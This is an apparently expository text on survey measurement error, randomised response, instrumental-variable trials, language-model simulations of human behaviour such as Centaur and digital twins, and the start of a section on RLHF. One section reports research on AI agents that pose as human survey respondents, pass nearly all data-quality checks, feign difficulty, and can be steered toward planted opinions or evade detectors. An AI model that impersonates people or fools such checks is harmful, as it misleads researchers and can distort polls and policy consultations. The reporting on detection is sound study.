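Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, combined studies that logged people's use of phones, social media and other digital media and also asked them to report it. Across 66 comparisons, with a total sample of about 52,000, reported and logged use correlated at only 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.42). Group averages were not much more accurate. In 49 comparisons, the average report was within 5% of the average log in three, too high in 23 and too low in 23.

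Errors of this size can hide real effects. If phone use truly correlates 0.20 with poor sleep, and people's reporting errors are unrelated to how they sleep, a researcher using self-reports will find a correlation of about 0.08. Errors can also create effects that don't exist. Parry and colleagues cite a study in which people's inaccuracy depended on their well-being. If unhappy people overestimate their phone use more than others do, phone use will correlate with unhappiness in a survey even if the two are unconnected. Logs also have faults, such as counting a background app as in use, but Parry and colleagues still expect them to be more accurate than memory.

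*Validating Self-Reported Turnout by Linking Public Opinion Surveys with Administrative Records* (Enamorado and Imai, 2020) compared two large surveys about the 2016 US presidential election with a national file of more than 180 million registered voters. About 59% of eligible people voted, but 76% of respondents in the American National Election Studies and 84% in the Cooperative Congressional Election Study said they had. Enamorado and Imai's software compared names, ages and addresses, allowing for misspellings, to estimate the probability that a respondent and a registered voter were the same person. Among respondents matched to someone with no recorded vote, 31–34% in the first survey and about 44% in the second said they had voted. In each survey, at least 93% of respondents matched to someone with a recorded vote correctly said they had voted.

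Reported turnout also exceeds official turnout outside the United States. *The Accuracy and Value of Voter Validation in National Surveys* cites a meta-analysis of 130 studies in 43 countries in which the gap averaged 13 percentage points.

False claims may not account for the whole gap between reported and actual turnout. People who agree to answer political surveys may vote more than others do, and an interview before an election may prompt people to vote. Simon Jackman and Bradley Spahn attributed six points of the gap in a 2012 survey to false claims, four to who took part and three to the prompting. In *Measuring Voter Registration and Turnout in Surveys*, Berent, Krosnick and Lupia (2016) argue that matching methods miss many registered people, so some honest voters appear to have lied. Enamorado and Imai's best reply is their figure for matched non-voters, because the software did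 find those people in the file. It may have matched some of them to the wrong person, such as a father with the same name as his son. But when human reviewers threw out doubtful matches in the first survey, the share of non-voters who claimed a vote fell only from 34% to 31%.

### Forgetting, looking good, carelessness and jokes

People who simply forget should err in both directions, as they did about their media use, and should be more accurate about a recent period. In *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* (2025), an app on the phones of 495 adolescents recorded an average of 1.64 hours of social media use. The adolescents' reports about the past year averaged 1.44 hours, and their reports just after the tracking averaged 1.63. Forgetting would explain why the second average was closer to the app's, but so would a change in their habits during the year.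 Individuals may also have made large errors that cancelled out in the averages.

The wish to look good biases survey answers in one direction. Many non-voters say they voted, but voters hardly ever deny voting. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, notes that false claims of voting are more common among people who value political participation, and Enamorado and Imai found more of them among educated and partisan respondents. These people may be the most embarrassed to admit that they didn't vote. But they also vote more often than others, so someone who missed the 2016 election could sincerely be remembering a different one. In 1999 Robert Belli and colleagues tested a question that both prompted people's memories and offered face-saving answers. Fewer people claimed to have voted, but because the question did both, the result does not show whether false claims came from lying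 or poor memory.

Careless respondents don't try to answer correctly. Many take surveys for small rewards and want to finish quickly. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, studied 11,114 people who had signed up online to take surveys. Of these, 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, 8% said they had been on a type of icebreaker of which only two were ever built, and 6% said they used a social network that Pew had invented. At least one of four such claims was made by 18% of respondents. Careless respondents also tend to pick the first option. When the option that undocumented immigrants should not be allowed to stay legally was listed first, 43% chose it, compared with 34% when it was listed second.

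Careless answers distort estimates of rare things the most. If 2% of people have done something and 5% of respondents say yes to every question, the survey estimate will be about 7%.

Jokers read the question, then choose a false answer because it is funny or shocking. Xitao Fan and colleagues reported in 2006 that home interviews showed nearly all the American teenagers who had claimed an artificial limb on a school questionnaire did not have one. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) describes a December 2023 poll in which one in five young Americans seemed to think that the Holocaust was a myth. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* reports that Pew then surveyed a randomly selected panel and found very few young people who denied the Holocaust. Jokes may have contributed to the earlier false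 result, but careless clicking could also have produced it. Pollsters could partly separate the two by reversing the order of the answers, which should affect people who click without reading more than people who are joking.

### Removing the careless answers

Mercer compared three ways of screening out bad respondents. The first removed everyone who made an impossible claim, the second used a commercial screening service, and the third kept only people whose name and address matched a voter file. The survey took place just after the 2024 presidential election, in which Donald Trump beat Kamala Harris by about two points.

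| Screening | People removed | Yes to 10 or more of 15 questions | Average effect of answer order | Reported vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 7 points | tie |
| Impossible claims | 18% | 1% | 3 points | Harris by 3 |
| Commercial service | 48% | 2% | 4 points | Harris by 6 |
| Voter file | 64% | 12% | 9 points | Harris by 7 |

Matching to the voter file made the answers worse, mainly because it removed careful people who preferred not to give their names. The other two methods left a more careful sample but moved its estimate of the election result further from the truth. Too many of the careful respondents supported Harris, and the careless ones had offset this by favouring Trump, whichever name came first. In an earlier survey about the 2020 election, respondents who said yes to almost everything mostly claimed to have voted for Joe Biden. Mercer suspects that many of them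 simply name the winner.

An analyst who judged the methods only by how closely they matched the election result would have kept the careless answers. Two errors can cancel out on one question but not on the next, so matching an official total is weaker evidence of a survey's accuracy than it seems.

### Warner's randomised response

None of this screening catches a person who reads every question carefully but lies in one answer. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed *randomised response*, which gives people less reason to lie by hiding what their answer means.

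Suppose the canteen manager wants to know how many customers have ever taken cake without paying. Each customer spins a pointer that the manager cannot see. With probability 0.7 it lands on "Have you taken cake without paying?", and otherwise on "Have you never taken cake without paying?" The customer answers yes or no without revealing the question. If a share π of customers have taken cake, the share who say yes is

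λ = 0.7π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.3 + 0.4π.

The manager can solve this for π. A yes rate of 42% gives π = (0.42 − 0.30)/0.4 = 0.30, so 30% of customers have taken cake. The manager learns the rate for the group but remains unsure about each customer. A yes raises the probability that a particular customer took cake from 30% to 50%, and a no lowers it to about 16%.

That still gives a nervous customer a reason to say no whatever the pointer shows. If one customer in ten does this, and these customers are as likely as the rest to have taken cake, the yes rate falls to 0.9 × 42%, or 37.8%. The formula then gives 19.5% instead of 30%. If all of these customers have taken cake, the yes rate is 35% and the estimate is 12.5%.

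The manager could not tell from a yes rate of 37.8% whether customers were following the rule. The rate would be the same if everyone followed the rule and 19.5% had taken cake, if a tenth of customers always said no and 30% of the rest had taken cake, or if a fifth always said no and 43% of the rest had taken cake.

Stephen Clark and Robert Desharnais showed in 1998 that adding a second group makes it possible to detect this kind of cheating. The manager assigns customers to the groups at random and swaps the probabilities of the two questions for the second group. If everyone follows the rule, the yes rates are 42% and 58%, which add up to 100%. If a tenth of customers always say no, the rates are 37.8% and 52.2%, which add up to 90%. The missing 10% is the share of cheats, and the manager can calculate that 30% of the other customers have taken cake. The cheats' answers don't show whether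 they took cake, so the share of all customers who did could be anywhere from 27% to 37%.

This repair works because the cheats always say no. If they chose their answers by tossing a coin instead, the rates would be 42.8% and 57.2%. These add up to 100%, so the manager would see no sign of a problem and estimate the share at 32%.

The added randomness also makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 honest customers, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points for a direct question and 3.9 for Warner's method. To match the direct question's precision, the manager would need about seven times as many customers. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance, which also affects other indirect methods. A small survey may do better with a direct question, even if a few people lie.

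### A test against an official result

Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro compared a direct question with randomised response and two other indirect methods, using a vote whose outcome was public. In a 2011 referendum, Mississippi voters rejected an anti-abortion measure. Some people who had voted against it might not want to say so in a conservative state. Imai outlines the study in the slides for *Sensitive Questions* (2015).

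In a *list experiment*, people say how many items on a list apply to them, but not which ones. A random half get a list with one extra, sensitive item. If their average count is 2.3 and the other group's is 1.9, about 40% of people counted the sensitive item. In an *endorsement experiment*, people rate something, and a random half first hear that a particular person or group supports it. Any difference between the two groups' ratings indicates how people feel about the supporter.

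The direct question substantially underestimated the vote against the measure. All three indirect methods came closer to the official result, and randomised response and the endorsement experiment had the least bias, according to a summary by PoliSciData, a publisher of political science textbooks. This is good evidence that many people hid their vote and that the indirect methods recovered much of what they hid. But comparing estimates with an official total cannot show whether each person followed the instructions, and errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out, as they did in Mercer's unscreened sample.

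Randomised response also failed when Allyson Holbrook and Jon Krosnick used it to ask about voter turnout. They concluded in 2010 that their results called the method's validity into question. Respondents have to understand an odd procedure, trust it and carry it out, and some surveys will get more cooperation than others.

### People who do not take the treatment

Participants in a randomised trial sometimes don't take the treatment they are assigned. In *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (1996), Joshua Angrist, Guido Imbens and Donald Rubin worked out what researchers can still learn when this happens.

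Suppose the canteen invites a random half of its customers to a cooking course that nobody else can attend, and 60% of those invited go. Six months later, a researcher scores everyone's diet out of 100. The invited group averages 69 and the uninvited group 66, so the invitation raised scores by 3 points on average.

Angrist, Imbens and Rubin sort people by what they would do under each assignment. *Compliers* take the treatment if assigned to it and not otherwise. *Never-takers* refuse it either way, *always-takers* take it either way, and *defiers* do the opposite of what they are assigned. Since nobody can attend the course without an invitation, the canteen has only compliers and never-takers. The 60% of invited people who attended are compliers. Because the researcher invited people at random, about 60% of the uninvited group are compliers too, although nobody can tell which ones.

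If the invitation does nothing for people who stay away, the whole 3-point difference comes from the compliers:

3 = 0.6 × (effect on compliers) + 0.4 × 0.

The course therefore raised the compliers' scores by 5 points on average. More generally, the effect on compliers is the difference in average outcomes between the groups divided by the difference in the share who took the treatment. The calculation rests on five assumptions:

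- The researcher assigned the treatment at random.
- Being assigned affects the outcome only through taking the treatment. This is the *exclusion restriction*.
- One person's assignment or treatment does not affect anyone else's outcome.
- There are no defiers.
- Assignment leads at least some people to take the treatment.

Comparing the people who attended with those who were not invited can overstate the effect of the course, because some of the difference may have existed beforehand. Suppose the attenders average 75, the invited customers who stayed away average 60, and the uninvited group averages 66. The attenders then lead the uninvited group by 9 points. But if never-takers also average 60 when nobody invites them, the uninvited compliers must average 70 for their group to reach 66. The course therefore raised the compliers' average by only 5 points, from 70 to 75.

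People who follow instructions often differ from those who do not. According to 1980 results from the Coronary Drug Project, an American trial of heart drugs, about 15% of men who took most of their placebo pills died within five years, compared with 28% of those who took fewer. The placebo contained no drug, so other differences between the men must explain most of the gap.

### What the trial leaves open

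The exclusion restriction is often the weakest of the five assumptions. An invitation might lead some people who skip the course to eat more vegetables anyway. If the invitation raised the never-takers' scores by 1 point, they would account for 0.4 of the 3 points, and the compliers' gain would be 4.3 points, not 5. The assumption is more likely to fail if the researcher scores diets from what people say they eat. Invited customers know that the canteen wants them to eat more vegetables, so they may say they do even if they don't.

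The data can sometimes show that an assumption is false. Suppose that 40% of the people assigned to a treatment refuse it, and 90% of those refusers recover. Refusers who recover then make up 36% of the assigned group. If the assigned and control groups are comparable, and assignment itself does not affect refusers, about 36% of the control group should be similar people who also recover. If the sample is large and only 30% of the whole control group recovers, the assumptions cannot all be right. Passing this check does not prove them, because it would rarely detect an effect of one percentage point on the refusers.

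Defiers become a problem once people in the control group can get the treatment. Suppose 60% of invited customers take a course, and 20% of uninvited customers find one elsewhere. The difference in attendance is 40 percentage points, so if the invited group gains 3 points on the outcome, the implied effect on compliers is 7.5 points, provided there are no defiers. But attendance would be the same if 50% of customers were compliers and 10% were defiers, who take a course only if they are not invited. If the course then helped compliers by 7 points and defiers by 5, the invited group would still gain 3 points, and the estimate of 7.5 would be larger than the effect on either group.

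Even when every assumption holds, the trial does not measure the course's effect on never-takers, because none of them took it. They might have gained more than the compliers, perhaps because they cook badly, or gained nothing, perhaps because they knew the course would not suit them. Their scores average 60 without the course, and scores can range only from 0 to 100, so the course could change their average by anything from −60 to +40. The average effect on all customers could then be anywhere from −21 to +19. To narrow this range, a researcher must assume that never-takers resemble compliers in some way, or persuade some of them to attend.

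Analysts can allow for broken rules in a survey or trial once they have assumed what the rule-breakers do. Warner's method can be corrected if the people who break its rules always answer no, and the trial gives a clear answer if the invitation has no effect on people who ignore it. Analysts can test part of such an assumption with a second group or a larger sample, but the rest has to come from other knowledge about the people involved. Inferring someone's aims from their behaviour similarly requires an assumption about how that person plans.

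### Surveys answered by AI programs

Checks for careless survey answers rely on bad respondents being inconsistent or missing obvious traps. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that could answer surveys as any of 6,000 invented people. It passed 99.8% of common data-quality checks, according to Mint's *AIs could turn opinion polls into gibberish*, and pretended to struggle with questions that are easy only for machines. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human (abstract reprinted in DC Sociological Society, *An AI threat to online survey research?*, 2025).

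The agent's operator could also control the opinions it expressed. When instructed never to give answers that were negative about China, the agent named Russia as America's greatest military threat 88% of the time. A small number of such responses could reverse the result of a close poll. If 1,500 real people split 51% to 49%, adding 31 fake supporters of the trailing candidate would be enough.

Westwood's experiment showed that an AI agent can pass the checks, but it did not show that many agents are taking surveys. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who get help from AI, agents that complete a survey when somebody gives them the link, and agents that maintain a survey company account on their own. They say that Westwood demonstrated only an agent with a link, and that an agent with an account would also have to build a believable history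 and pass checks on its device and behaviour. One of the paper's five authors works for the survey company Prolific, and another used to advise it.

Prolific also paid for a 2026 study of how common such agents are, which Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes. The study's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not human, and about 16% of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In a test, the detector had caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of 124 completed by people. But a detector that wrongly flags 2% of people would still have about an 8% chance of flagging none of 124, so all the flags at the 12 companies could be false alarms. A more serious uncertainty is that the test may not have represented agents designed to evade the detector. Westwood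 points out that outsiders cannot check the results because Prolific has not released the detector.

The flagged answers were also poor, while the chatbots the researchers tested did better than people on nearly every measure. The researchers therefore suspect that older, scripted programs wrote the flagged answers. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that Leib Litman traced many other apparent bots to people abroad who spoke little English and filled in surveys for money.

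People who get help from AI are easier to find. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, and recorded what they typed, copied and pasted. They suspected AI use if someone copied a question and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted in an answer to every open question, or admitted it. In the basic version of the survey, they suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. The Mechanical Turk figure is much higher than Prolific's 16% partly because it includes people who were present but used AI to write.

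Xu and Malkin had no independent proof of who had used AI, but the suspected answers were unusual in other ways. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected users across both platforms named a scientist, often Alan Turing, compared with only one of the other 153 participants. Suspected users were also less likely to want drone operators to delete their data, so their answers could have misled a researcher about people's views on privacy. They did worse on a reading question that chatbots answer easily, perhaps because they used AI for the writing and clicked through the rest themselves.

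Asking people whether they had used AI did little to identify those who had. All 150 participants on Prolific said they had not, including the five whom Xu and Malkin suspected of using it. Xu and Malkin suspected none of the 50 people they had asked in advance to avoid AI, compared with four of the 50 in the basic version, but a difference that small could be chance. On Mechanical Turk, blocking copy and paste reduced suspected AI use but led to more one-word and irrelevant answers.

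Xu and Malkin found that AI agents often identified themselves and declined to take a survey meant for humans. An operator who wants the survey payment would choose an agent that does neither, or instruct one not to. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that text detectors easily recognised simple AI use but did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole person. These agents still left clues in how they behaved across a survey, and combining several clues improved detection. But targeted instructions can remove any single clue, so a detector that works today may not work on next year's agents.

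Fake responses can have motives other than money. *AI bots are now trying to sabotage public health policies* (Sarwar, October 2026) reported what researchers called the first documented large-scale bot interference in a formal public health consultation. The consultation was about a ban on disposable vapes. *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (Dimock, October 2026) listed fake respondents among the reasons that the US midterm elections were hard to poll.

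Pollsters can keep most fake respondents out by choosing whom to ask. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026) calculates that someone with five AI accounts, each completing 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could earn $30,000 a month from surveys that anyone can join. Pew instead writes to randomly chosen home addresses. Each person has one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month on average, so there is little to gain from automating the answers. This establishes that respondents exist, but not that they tell the truth. In 2016, the American National Election Studies also drew addresses at random and sent interviewers to some of them, and 78% of the people they interviewed said they had voted.

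## Computer models trained on large records of human behaviour

Pollsters try to learn what people do or think from what they say. Another approach is to train a computer model on a huge number of past choices to predict the next one. The model does not have to explain anyone's behaviour, so its accuracy gives a rough measure of how predictable people are and how much existing theories leave out.

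In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues trained models on people's choices between pairs of gambles similar to those of Allais. Their dataset had 9,831 pairs, while the largest earlier one had fewer than 300. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) explains that size matters because people's choices are so noisy that general-purpose machine learning needs a great many of them.

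Peterson and colleagues trained neural networks on about 9,000 of the pairs and tested them on the rest. Some networks had to follow a theory. One had to value gambles by their expected utility, using whatever utilities fitted best. Another could also distort the probabilities, as in *prospect theory*, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choice. A third mixed different versions of these theories, depending on the gambles. The least constrained network could combine the numbers in both gambles in any way.

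| Theory built into the network | Correct about which gamble most people chose | Share of the achievable gain |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 81.4% | 90% |
| Prospect theory | 82.3% | 93% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.2% | 98% |
| None | 84.8% | 100% |

The last column uses a measure that the economist Drew Fudenberg and colleagues call *completeness*:

completeness = (theory's score − baseline score) / (best achievable score − baseline score).

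The baseline is a coin toss, which is right 50% of the time. Nobody knows the best achievable score, so the unconstrained network's score stands in for it. A better network would show that all the theories are less complete than they now appear.

Expected utility and prospect theory did well, but the mixture and the unconstrained network had an advantage because they could let the appeal of one gamble depend on the other gamble. No theory that gives each gamble a fixed value can do this, so their advantage is further evidence against the utilities of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. When the training data contained only a few hundred pairs of gambles, the traditional theories predicted better than the flexible networks. Psychologists may therefore have settled on simple theories partly because they had little data.

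Predicting what most people will choose is easier than predicting what one person will choose. If someone takes cake at lunch on a random 80% of days, no model can predict their daily choice correctly more than 80% of the time in the long run. Researchers call the best score that this randomness allows the *noise ceiling*.

### Centaur

Peterson and colleagues' networks predicted only choices between gambles. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Nature, 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced Centaur, a single model for many kinds of experiment. They first assembled Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. They rewrote each person's session as plain text, with the instructions, what the person saw, which key they pressed and what happened next.

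They then further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict the key presses. They left the original model unchanged and trained only a set of added numbers, equal to 0.15% of its size. The training took about five days on one graphics processor.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They also tested it on experiments outside Psych-101. One replaced a familiar story about spaceships with a story about magic carpets, one added a third option to a task that normally has two, and one used logic questions from a law school admission test. The table shows the geometric average of the probabilities each model gave to the choices people actually made, calculated from the published scores.

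| Test | Centaur | Llama without extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic questions | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur did better than the specialised model in all but one of the familiar experiments where Binz and colleagues had one to compare. The comparison favoured Centaur in one respect, because each specialised model used the same settings for everybody, while Centaur could adjust its predictions to the choices a person had already made in the session.

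Binz and colleagues could estimate a noise ceiling for two experiments, which show how much a person's earlier choices helped Centaur. When Centaur was given those choices, it exceeded the ceiling, because the usual estimate ignores patterns across a person's choices. When it had to predict each choice separately, it only matched the specialised models and reached about half of the ceiling.

### Whether Centaur uses the task

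Critics suspected that the model Centaur relied on a person's earlier choices instead of on the task. Using earlier choices is reasonable, since a person who has been patient so far will probably stay patient. But Xie and Zhu argued in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that Centaur still beat specialised models when the text contained no task.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text of the four experiments Centaur had predicted best. When they removed the instructions, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. When they left only the key presses, it beat them on two. They also replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time. Centaur did not switch to predicting J, and again beat the specialised models on all four. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial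 statistical patterns and does not understand instructions.

The false instruction is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rest of the text still showed the participant pressing other keys. Anyone would expect a person who had already ignored an instruction many times to keep ignoring it. Liu and Ding also report that every alteration made Centaur's predictions worse, so the model was using some of the information they removed.

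In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and tested eight of them on altered text from 27 experiments. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over chance. When Oh and Gobet also replaced what participants had seen and the results of their choices with vague phrases such as "a shape", the models did worse than chance. Xie and Zhu's finding held for the two sequential tasks in their study, but not on average across the 27 experiments.

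This is good evidence that such models use the content of an experiment, but it may exaggerate how much they use it. A model that only lacked information should perform at chance, and these performed below chance, so the odd wording probably misled them as well. In addition, Oh and Gobet tested smaller relatives of Centaur, not Centaur itself.

Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind at all. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition and behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest told The New York Times (2025) that prediction was "a red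 herring" because Binz and colleagues had not used a theory of cognition to build the model.

Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking* reports that Centaur's creators did not answer questions about Liu and Ding's findings before the article came out. The creators' Nature paper claims less than some of the criticism suggests. It presents Centaur as a step towards a unified theory, and leaves the work of turning the model into a theory to future research.

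### Simulating particular people

Centaur has data on each participant from only one session of an experiment. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tried to simulate particular people across many topics. They recruited 1,052 American adults and had an AI interview each of them for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants also completed surveys, played games for money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again.

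To simulate someone, the researchers gave a language model that person's interview, survey answers or both, and told it to answer as that person would. They left out the answers they wanted to predict and removed questions that overlapped with the interview. The latest version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The table gives the results for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances.

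| Source of the answers | Matched the person's first answer |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| Everyone's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from age, race, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

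The study's first version became known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this was a ratio, meaning that the simulations were 85% as accurate as people's own repeated answers. Such a ratio can make a simulation seem better than it is. On the new figures, the best simulation scores 92%, but giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75%. Completeness is more informative because it measures how much of the distance from the most common answer to people's own consistency a simulation covers. The best simulation covers about two-thirds, and one based on the interview alone covers half.

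A forecast can also be right more often than people repeat their own answers. The canteen user who takes cake on a random 80% of days makes the same choice on two given days only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a forecast of cake is right 80% of the time. If every survey question offered two answers and people wavered equally on all of them, a forecaster could be right about 88% of the time when people's consistency was 79.5%.

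The two-hour interviews helped to predict people's survey answers, but not their choices when money was at stake. In five economic games, such as deciding how much to give to a stranger, simulations based on interviews and surveys had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again two weeks later.

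### Right on average and wrong about individuals

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. A *digital twin* is a simulation of a particular person built from data about them. The researchers built each twin from a person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects from privacy to luxury goods, and compared them with their twins on 164 outcomes.

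| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None (language model) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins that also did. A correlation of 0.20 means that the twins accounted for about 4% of the variation in people's answers. Other language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, gave similar results, and the best version reached a correlation of 0.23.

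To see why the two measures differ, suppose five canteen customers rate the cake 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Forecast ratings | Forecast average (true average 4) | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 0.80 | none |
| 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 4 | 0.60 | −1 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 | 0.83 | 1 |

The first forecast gets the average exactly right and scores 0.80 for accuracy, even though it makes the same prediction for every customer. The second gets both the average and the spread right, but predicts that the customer who likes the cake most will like it least. Errors about individuals cancel in an average if they are too high as often as they are too low. A manager deciding how much cake to bake could therefore use either forecast. An assistant choosing lunch for each customer would do better with the third, although it overestimates how much everyone likes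 cake.

Newer work makes predictions about groups without using individual data. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups in opinion surveys 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model using demographic facts. On new questions, about 4.7% of the system's predicted answers would have had to change to match the real distribution. The figure was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, which had no special training for the task.

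Models can also get averages wrong. Peng and colleagues' digital twins differed from people by 0.35 standard deviations on the average outcome. A random sample of about ten people would have given roughly equally good estimates.

Park and colleagues found a much larger benefit from detailed information than Peng and colleagues did. The choice of language model may explain part of this, but the questions probably matter more. Someone's interview or survey answers contain many clues to their views on religion and politics, which the General Social Survey covers, but fewer to how they will react to an unfamiliar hiring algorithm. Park and colleagues' first version also reported higher correlations because it compared answers across questions for each person, so predicting what nearly everyone thinks raised the correlations. The same difference in method separates Morris and colleagues' results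 on self-knowledge from Cash and Oppenheimer's.

### Predictions after a change of circumstances

A model can predict people well in familiar conditions and badly once the conditions change. The carpet story was a mild change, because the underlying task stayed the same. Oh and Gobet tested their models on 18 experiments outside Psych-101. All fourteen models beat the best language model that had not been trained on human choices when predicting new participants in familiar experiments, but only three did so on the new experiments. Larger models predicted the new experiments better, whereas size hardly mattered for the familiar ones. Collecting data from more people in the same experiments would therefore probably help less than collecting data from more kinds of experiment.

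Park and colleagues' five experiments tested a different sort of change, the difference between a control group and a treated group. Simulations based on interviews and surveys overestimated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. A researcher who used such an estimate to plan a study would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people needed. The simulations ranked the five effects well, with a correlation of 0.92, but with so few experiments the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.99.

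A language model may also reproduce the result of a famous experiment because it has memorised it. The default effect is people's tendency to stick with whatever option someone has selected for them in advance. Peng and colleagues' twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment, but none in a newly designed one. The language model's training text probably included descriptions of the classic result.

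The twins were also too rational. They knew facts that their human counterparts did not, and they resisted some well-known biases. The Centaur team's follow-up, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), suggests one cause. Post-training, the further training that makes a language model a useful assistant, made behaviour less human-like in every model family tested, and the effect was larger in newer models. Improving a model as an assistant may therefore make it a worse stand-in for people, unless developers find a way to keep both abilities.

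All these tests also kept the predictions from the people concerned, who might have acted differently if they had seen them.

### What people want and why they act

*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) distinguishes a forward model, which predicts decisions, from an inverse model, which infers what produced them. Centaur and the digital twins are forward models. Even a perfect forward model would not be enough to identify a person's aims, because opposite aims can produce the same behaviour.

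A forward model can still help researchers find the reasons behind people's choices. Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which people chose between two products, each with a positive or negative rating from four experts of differing reliability. The language model DeepSeek-R1 suggested that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. On a measure of misfit, where lower is better, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5. Binz and colleagues then examined choices that Centaur had predicted well and the rule had not, and replaced the strict tie-break with a blend of two shortcuts: counting all the experts equally, and giving each expert half the weight of the one before. The new rule scored 71.7, as good as Centaur, and is much easier to understand.

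Binz and colleagues concluded that people combine shortcuts rather than compute a weighted sum. Their formula can't show this, because a blend of two weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. An equal blend gives the four experts weights of 1, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.56. Someone who computed a weighted sum with those weights would make the same choices. The earlier weighted-sum model had performed worse partly because it assigned the same relative weights to everyone. Centaur helped find a better description of what people chose, but how they reached those choices is still uncertain.

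Interviews add a different kind of information. Park and colleagues found that the interviews contained the answers to about one in ten of the survey questions they scored, and some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The model could use this fact whether or not the student understood why they had chosen to study. Summaries that kept the facts but dropped the person's way of speaking did almost as well as the full interviews (68.7% compared with 69.4%).

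People who are wrong about their own reasons can still give useful information. A canteen customer may wrongly say that they choose cake for its icing, and in the same conversation mention that they will start a diet on Monday. A model trained on till receipts would continue to predict cake after Monday, because the receipts do not record the customer's plan.

A simulation built from an interview can also reproduce the person's errors. Someone who falsely tells the interviewer that they voted will probably say the same in a later survey. If the simulation predicts that answer, it will count as accurate even though the person did not vote.

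## AI systems that learn from human judgments and behaviour

Researchers built Centaur and the digital twins to predict human behaviour. Companies that make chatbots and social media feeds also collect huge numbers of human choices, but they use them to decide what their systems should do. A chatbot learns from people's judgments of its answers, and a feed learns from what its users click on, watch and reply to. In both cases, the developer has to assume something about how these choices relate to what people want.

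### From comparisons to rewards

Chatbot developers commonly use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Paid annotators see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use these labels to train a *reward model*, a program that gives any answer a score, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The Bradley–Terry formula, published in 1952, connects the scores to the labels. If R(a) and R(b) are the scores of two answers to the same request, then

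P(annotator prefers a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(a) − R(b)])).

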